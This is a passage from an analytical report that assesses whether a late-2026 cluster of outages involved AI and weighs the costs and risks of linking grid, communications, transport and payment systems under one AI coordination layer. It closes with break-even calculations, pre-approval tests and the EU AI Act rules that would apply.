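As of early December, no published finding attributed any of the five outages to an AI system. Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI agents. The NSA outage is the strongest case for an indirect role. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, writes that the agency was patching PHP flaws that came to light in October. The Associated Press reports that AI tools are uncovering new vulnerabilities that organisations then race to patch. If such a tool found the PHP flaws, AI helped to create the need for the patch. But Matishak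 (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported on November 18 that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability.

### Coincidence, common cause or propagation

To explain a cluster, an assessor can compare what each explanation predicts:

| Evidence | Coincidence | Common cause | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No pattern beyond the usual rate | Failures follow a shared event | Each failure follows another along a link |
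| Who fails | No excess among those that share a part or a link | Those that share a part, linked or not | Those with links, whatever parts they use |
| What would have prevented it | Separate fixes | Removing the shared part or staging its updates | Cutting or buffering the link |

The first step is to check whether the cluster of outages needs a shared explanation. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But Downdetector counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

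At five major outages a month, a six-day period has one on average. If outages occur independently, about 8% of six-day periods have three or more, or roughly five periods a year. A period with five or more would occur about once every four or five years. So coincidence is a reasonable explanation for three major outages close together, and a weaker but still possible one for five.

The right number of incidents is unclear because Downdetector's count doesn't cover the NSA's internal network, and people chose the dates and incidents after noticing a cluster. Hochstein lists nine incidents for the same six days, including login trouble at the hotel company Marriott that might have received little attention in another week. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that Downdetector's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

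Next, the assessor should look for a shared part or event and compare organisations that had it with similar ones that did not. Suppose six of 100 companies that installed a certain patch had an outage that week, compared with two of 100 that did not install it. The rate is three times as high, but even if the patch had no effect, at least six of the eight outages would fall in the patched group about one time in seven. With 1,000 companies in each group and 60 outages against 20, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

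This comparison is not yet possible for the November cluster. Several outages involved software changes, but so does much of the daily work of any large organisation. Hochstein found that only the reports on the NSA explicitly mentioned vulnerability patching. Even a common cause would not have to involve AI. For example, many companies restrict software changes before the end-of-year holidays, so they may make more in November.

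If AI has sped up software work almost everywhere, there may be no unaffected group left for comparison. An assessor would then need to know how many software changes organisations make each month and what share of them fail. If organisations make twice as many changes and the failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000, outages from changes will double, but if AI also improves testing enough to halve that rate, the total will stay the same. Downdetector's low 30-day count is weak evidence against a large increase so far.

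Failures spread within some of the incidents. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank had delays on transactions involving Chase, which fits a failure that moved along payment links. There is no comparable evidence that a failure spread from Microsoft to the FAA or from Apple to the NSA.

A less obvious possible case of propagation occurred on November 16, when United Airlines lost several applications its pilots use while delays from the ground stop continued. A backlog of crew changes could have overloaded the applications, but the timing could also be a coincidence. Logs of unusual demand just before the failure would make propagation more likely, while evidence of a faulty update at normal demand would make it less likely. United has not published a detailed cause.

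### What the record can test

None of these outages involved a single AI layer controlling several infrastructures. The Amazon outage involved automation in one company's cloud, and Amazon doesn't attribute the fault to an AI model in its account. Anthropic's AI services also had errors on November 13, but Hochstein found no published details of the failure, and there is no sign that the errors spread to any infrastructure.

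These outages therefore rule out some models. A model that covers only line overloads can't explain the Iberian blackout, and one in which failures spread only through links can't explain the CrowdStrike outage. Queues and retries also matter, because Amazon, Microsoft and the FAA all had systems that failed under excess demand. But none of these cases clearly required the repeated two-way feedback between a grid and its communications that makes the two-network model collapse so abruptly.

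Large outages are a biased sample, and the record of them can't show how often a shared layer would fail or how often coordination prevents a cascade. Nobody has run a shared layer long enough to measure its failure rate, so the absence of failures sets no useful upper limit on that rate. Prevented cascades are hard to count because investigators rarely study disturbances that operators contain.

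To calibrate the models, operators would have to record small and large disturbances in the same format:

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Propagation rate m | Start time, place and repair time of every failure, including those that stopped at once |
| Failures passed to and from the layer, a and b | Logs from the layer and each infrastructure, with synchronised clocks |
| Tolerance α | How long each node ran without the layer, and what it did when the fallback ended |
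| Rate of wrong commands | Every command, the data behind it and its result |
| Common-mode share β | Which organisations had the faulty part, which of them failed, and which did not |
| Benefit of coordination | Disturbances the layer contained, replayed with separate controllers |
| Recovery | Queue lengths, retries and the order in which nodes reconnected |

Drills could supply some of this data sooner, but they must be isolated from live systems. Workday, which supplies payroll software, had an outage on November 13 after services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to live databases, according to Hochstein. A region that tests its fallback should first check that the test can't send commands to real equipment.

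Independent investigators would also need access to the records. The Iberian panel could compare data from many companies, but no equivalent US panel is investigating the November cluster. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents, has had no members since January 2025, so the affected institutions have mostly investigated themselves. Each institution can explain its own failure, but a shared cause may become visible only when someone compares their logs.

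## Combining the estimates and deciding whether to couple

Operators will have to decide whether to adopt a shared layer long before they have the records to calibrate these models. In the meantime, an assessor can combine the estimated benefits and harms in one calculation and check how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision.

### The break-even rate

The example region has 40 disturbances a year, and 2% of them become large cascades. If each large cascade causes one unit of loss, the region loses 0.8 units a year. If the layer halves that share to 1%, it prevents 0.4 units of loss a year.

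The main cost on the other side is a joint failure, in which all four infrastructures have a large cascade at once. Four separate cascades would cost four units. A joint failure costs more because each infrastructure needs the others in order to recover: repair crews need fuel, phones and a way to pay suppliers. Suppose it costs 20 units. The layer breaks even when

20 × (joint failures per year) = 0.4

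which is 0.02 a year, or one joint failure in 50 years. (All the region's numbers in this section are illustrative.)

Two corrections make the requirement stricter. First, wrong commands can cause large cascades in one infrastructure at a time. Suppose each of the four infrastructures receives 0.05 harmful commands a year that get past the interlock, and each command puts ten nodes out of service. About 83% of these commands would start a large cascade, adding 4 × 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.17 cascades a year. The layer's net reduction is then 0.23 large cascades a year, so it breaks even at one joint failure in 85 years.

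Second, if four separate controllers with similar error rates would save 0.3 of the 0.4 units, sharing saves only 0.1 more. Joint failures caused by sharing would then have to occur less than once every 200 years.

### Average loss and worst case

At the simple break-even rate of one joint failure in 50 years, the region loses 0.8 units a year on average with or without the layer, but the risks are very different:

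| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Years with no large cascade | 45% | 66% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Chance of a joint failure in a year | About 10⁻⁸ | 2% |

The 10⁻⁸ figure holds only if the four infrastructures fail independently. Each has a 0.2/52, or 0.4%, chance of a large cascade in a given week. Raising that to the fourth power gives the chance that all four have one in the same week, and multiplying by 52 gives about 10⁻⁸ per year. Shared storms would make the true figure much higher. But even if storms alone caused a joint failure once in 1,000 years, the layer would make joint failures about 20 times as likely.

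Most years would be better with the layer. After 20 years, two thirds of regions in this position would have had no joint failures and half as many large cascades as before. Their operators could reasonably believe the layer had been a success.

The two columns have the same average loss, so planners who minimise average loss have no reason to prefer either. Planners who guard against the worst case would reject the layer, though the strictest worst-case rule can't justify that choice. It compares only the worst possible outcomes, regardless of their likelihood, and a joint failure is possible with or without the layer. A more practical approach is to set a ceiling on the rate of joint failures, such as one in 1,000 years, and reject any design that exceeds it.

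Supporters of the average-loss rule argue that ordinary cascades matter too. Over 50 years, the layer would prevent 20 of them, and some of those would harm people as badly as part of a joint failure would. If 100 similar regions adopted the layer, each year they would have 40 fewer large cascades but two joint failures. A national government could spread those losses and send crews from one region to another. If a joint failure is worse than 20 units, supporters would raise the number rather than change the rule.

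The case for a ceiling is partly that a single region can't spread its losses in this way. It might not recover from its first joint failure, in which case it would lose the savings of the following decades. The inputs that matter most are also the least certain. Nobody has measured what a joint failure of four infrastructures costs, and if the true cost is 40 units, the break-even rate falls to one in 100 years. The estimated rate of joint failures could be corrected only very slowly from experience, since it would take 150 years without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 50 years.

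Nagaraj and Lee add a reason for a regulator to set the ceiling. In their model, owners whose systems can infect each other spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others, and the shortfall grows the farther a failure can spread. A bank in the region would have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect the grid.

A layer with one joint failure in 2,000 years passes both rules, and one with a joint failure every ten years fails both. The rules disagree only when the rate is between one in 50 years and one in 1,000 years, where the layer lowers the average loss but exceeds the ceiling. In that range, the ceiling seems the better rule for a single region, since the average depends on a rate that nobody can yet measure. A national insurer covering many separate regional layers would have more reason to use the average, provided that the layers don't share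 a model.

### Which inputs change the answer most

Varying the inputs requires a base case that includes the causes of joint failure. This one assumes that the layer goes down completely once a year, and that nine in ten of the outages still under way end in each four-hour period, so one outage in 100 lasts more than eight hours. It also assumes that all four infrastructures have a fallback that lasts eight hours, and that any longer outage causes a joint failure.

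Wrong commands can also cause a joint failure. If 5% of harmful commands reach all four infrastructures at once (β = 0.05), such a command occurs 0.0025 times a year. All four infrastructures have a large cascade in 47% of those cases (0.83⁴), or 0.0012 times a year. Each joint failure adds 16 units of loss to the four units from the separate cascades.

| Effect | Units per year |
|---|---|
| Large cascades prevented | +0.400 |
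| Large cascades from wrong commands | −0.166 |
| Joint failures from outages longer than eight hours, 20 × 0.01 | −0.200 |
| Extra cost when wrong commands cause a joint failure, 16 × 0.0012 | −0.019 |
| Net saving | +0.015 |

The base case is close to break-even, so it shows which changes would tip the decision:

| Change from the base case | One joint failure in | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|
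| None | 89 years | +0.02 |
| Fallback of 4 hours | 10 years | −1.78 |
| Fallback of 12 hours | 460 years | +0.20 |
| No interlock, so ten times as many harmful commands | 46 years | −1.65 |
| Limit of five nodes per command | 100 years | +0.14 |
| β of 1% | 98 years | +0.03 |
| β of 50% | 46 years | −0.16 |
| Two infrastructures joined | 85 years | +0.06 |

Fallback time changes the answer most, followed closely by the interlock. The share of common failures matters less here because the interlock has already made harmful commands rare. The inputs also compound. With no interlock and a β of 50%, the region loses 3.4 units a year, compared with the 1.8 predicted by adding the two separate effects. An assessor should therefore also test combinations of bad values.

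The last row assumes that the cost of a joint failure grows with the square of the number of infrastructures, so it is 5 units for two and 20 for four. The benefit grows only in proportion to the number, so joining two saves more than joining four. Attackers could further reduce the savings from joining more infrastructures, which the calculation leaves out. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the risk of a joint failure rises with the number of systems when the attacker's prize grows with that number and the cost of the attack doesn't.

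The effect of fallback time depends on how common long outages are assumed to be. If they are more common than in the base case, and the share of outages longer than a given time falls only in inverse proportion to that time, one in 20 would exceed eight hours and the region would need a fallback of about 37 hours to break even. This is a realistic concern, since Amazon's outage in 2025 lasted 14 and a half hours and Microsoft's in November 2026 lasted nearly 24. The 30 minutes given for power in the region's record would be far too short under either assumption, because even in the base case three outages in four last longer than that.

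The layer's authority to command equipment affects several inputs. If the layer only advises and operators keep running the equipment themselves, they respond more slowly, so the layer saves only 0.2 units a year. But reviewers catch 80% of the harmful advice, and in an outage the region loses only the layer's help. The net saving is then 0.16 units a year, about ten times that of the base case, and joint failures occur once in 4,200 years. Reducing the layer's authority may therefore be the best single change, as long as the operators stay able to work without it.

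The parties may still disagree about the probabilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticises the usual "predict-then-act" approach because it leads to gridlock when people can't agree on a forecast and to overconfidence when the forecast is wrong. The alternative is robust decision making, which tests each option across hundreds of plausible futures to find one that works acceptably in most of them.

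Suppose joint failures under full coupling happen on average once every 20, 100 or 1,000 years, and each costs 10, 20 or 50 units, which gives nine combinations. If full coupling saves 0.4 units a year before joint failures, it beats no coupling in five of the nine and loses 2.1 units a year in the worst. An advisory layer that saves half as much but has a tenth as many joint failures beats no coupling in eight and loses 0.05 units a year in the worst. People who disagree about the failure rate could still agree on the advisory layer.

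### Tests before approval

Each of the following tests checks an input to the calculation or a risk that the calculation leaves out.

A drill with the layer switched off measures the fallback time. It should last as long as the proposal says the region can manage without the layer, and cover all four infrastructures at once, because they may depend on the same repair crews or fuel trucks. It should also include the reconnection, when queues can form. But staff usually know about a drill in advance, and operators are unlikely to risk one during a storm. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure has to run continuously, which limits when it can be tested, so a drill may cover just one district on a quiet night. Ten successful drills would show only that the chance of failure in similar conditions is below 26%, with 95% confidence. Operators should repeat the drill every year, since manual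 skills fade.

A replay with wrong commands tests the interlocks and reviewers by inserting harmful commands into simulations of recorded disturbances. Some commands should reach all four infrastructures at once, and others should be split into many small steps that add up to a large one. If the interlocks block 300 out of 300, the share that gets through is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for commands like those in the test. The replay can miss errors that nobody thought to include. It can also mislead if the simulator's equipment settings are wrong, a problem the Iberian blackout exposed.

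The shared-signal test is the herding simulation described earlier. The calculation doesn't include herding because nobody knows how often it would occur, so a failed test should block approval whatever the net saving. The test can miss signals and systems that the assessor left out, such as a neighbouring region's layer. A new model version may respond differently, so the supplier should repeat the test after every major update.

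Staged updates limit the harm from a flaw in a new version, but a short first stage can miss a rare one. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each node each day. If the supplier first updates 5% of the region's 2,400 linked nodes, the flaw has an 11% chance of appearing within a day and a 57% chance within a week. Once all the nodes have the update, it would appear more than twice a day on average. Even a long first stage can miss a flaw that appears only in a heatwave or on a certain date. Urgent security patches create pressure to skip stages, so the approval should specify who may do that and how many infrastructures can receive a patch on the same day.

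Finally, before they see any results, the operators should state the rate of joint failures above which they will refuse to couple. Nobody can observe the actual rate directly, so the assessor has to estimate it from the outage rate, the fallback time, the rate of harmful commands and β. The estimate will be too low if it omits a way for all four infrastructures to fail together.

Suppose the ceiling is one joint failure in 1,000 years. The base case far exceeds it, at one in 89 years. With a 12-hour fallback and a limit of five nodes per command, the estimate falls to one in 985 years, which is still slightly too high. A supplier could bring it under the ceiling by assuming 0.98 outages a year instead of one. The ceiling should therefore apply to the upper end of the estimated range, so that suppliers would gain less from small adjustments to their assumptions.

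The operators also need a plan for what to do if the estimate rises after approval. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have committed. They could also post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. In the region, the grid operator might commit to disconnecting from the layer within an hour if the phone company's drill fails, so the phone company could plan for the disconnection. Mengesha warns that badly chosen triggers can cause false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

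### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the duties for such systems as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its decisions and stop it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. They should also remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

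These duties do not apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

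Systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The exemption covers the type of system, so a supplier that lawfully puts one unit into service before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. The amendment's explanation of this exemption does not address whether connecting a layer to another infrastructure counts as a design change. A region that approves a layer in 2027 should therefore write the duties it wants into the contract.

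The high-risk category is also narrow. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, an infrastructure system has to meet three conditions, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them:

- Its intended use is as a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It serves critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
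- Its user is an organisation that the government has designated as a critical entity.

In its draft examples, the European Commission classifies AI largely by how directly it can prevent harm. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but AI that only analyses traffic flow is not. A tool that warns a grid's control centre of a likely outage is also not high-risk, because an operator decides what to do.

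A harder case is a forecast of grid imbalances, made every 15 minutes under human supervision. The Commission accepts that forecast errors could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but it does not class the forecast as high-risk because it finds no direct link between the system and the potential harm. In cascade models, failures spread through indirect links of this kind, and a wrong forecast could lead many power stations to act on the same mistake.

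The final amendment, which came after the draft guidelines, may change some of these answers. It excludes AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A court might apply that exception to a forecast that can destabilise the grid. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not seem to have published final guidelines.

For the example region, the draft rules would probably give this result:

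| What the layer does | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Commands switches and batteries in the grid | Probably, if its purpose includes preventing dangerous overloads |
| Reroutes communications traffic | Probably not, if its purpose is to optimise the network |
| Advises freight companies on routes | Probably not, because it does not manage road traffic |
| Sets limits on payments | Not as infrastructure, because finance is not among the listed sectors |

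So the same layer could be high-risk in one infrastructure and not be subject to the duties in the other three, even though a single flaw could affect all four. Supervision may also be divided. The EU's AI Office will be the sole supervisor of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, but the amendment leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities.

The guidelines classify a system by what it does in a given use, and the number of infrastructures that share it is not one of the three conditions. The duty to manage risks could be read to include joint failures, but the AI Act sets no maximum rate for them.

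Two other EU laws come closer to regulating joint use. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated operators to consider in their risk assessments how far they and other sectors depend on each other. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to assess the risk of relying too heavily on one technology supplier and gives European authorities oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. Neither law sets a ceiling on joint failures, so the region's operators would have to agree on one or ask their regulators to set it.
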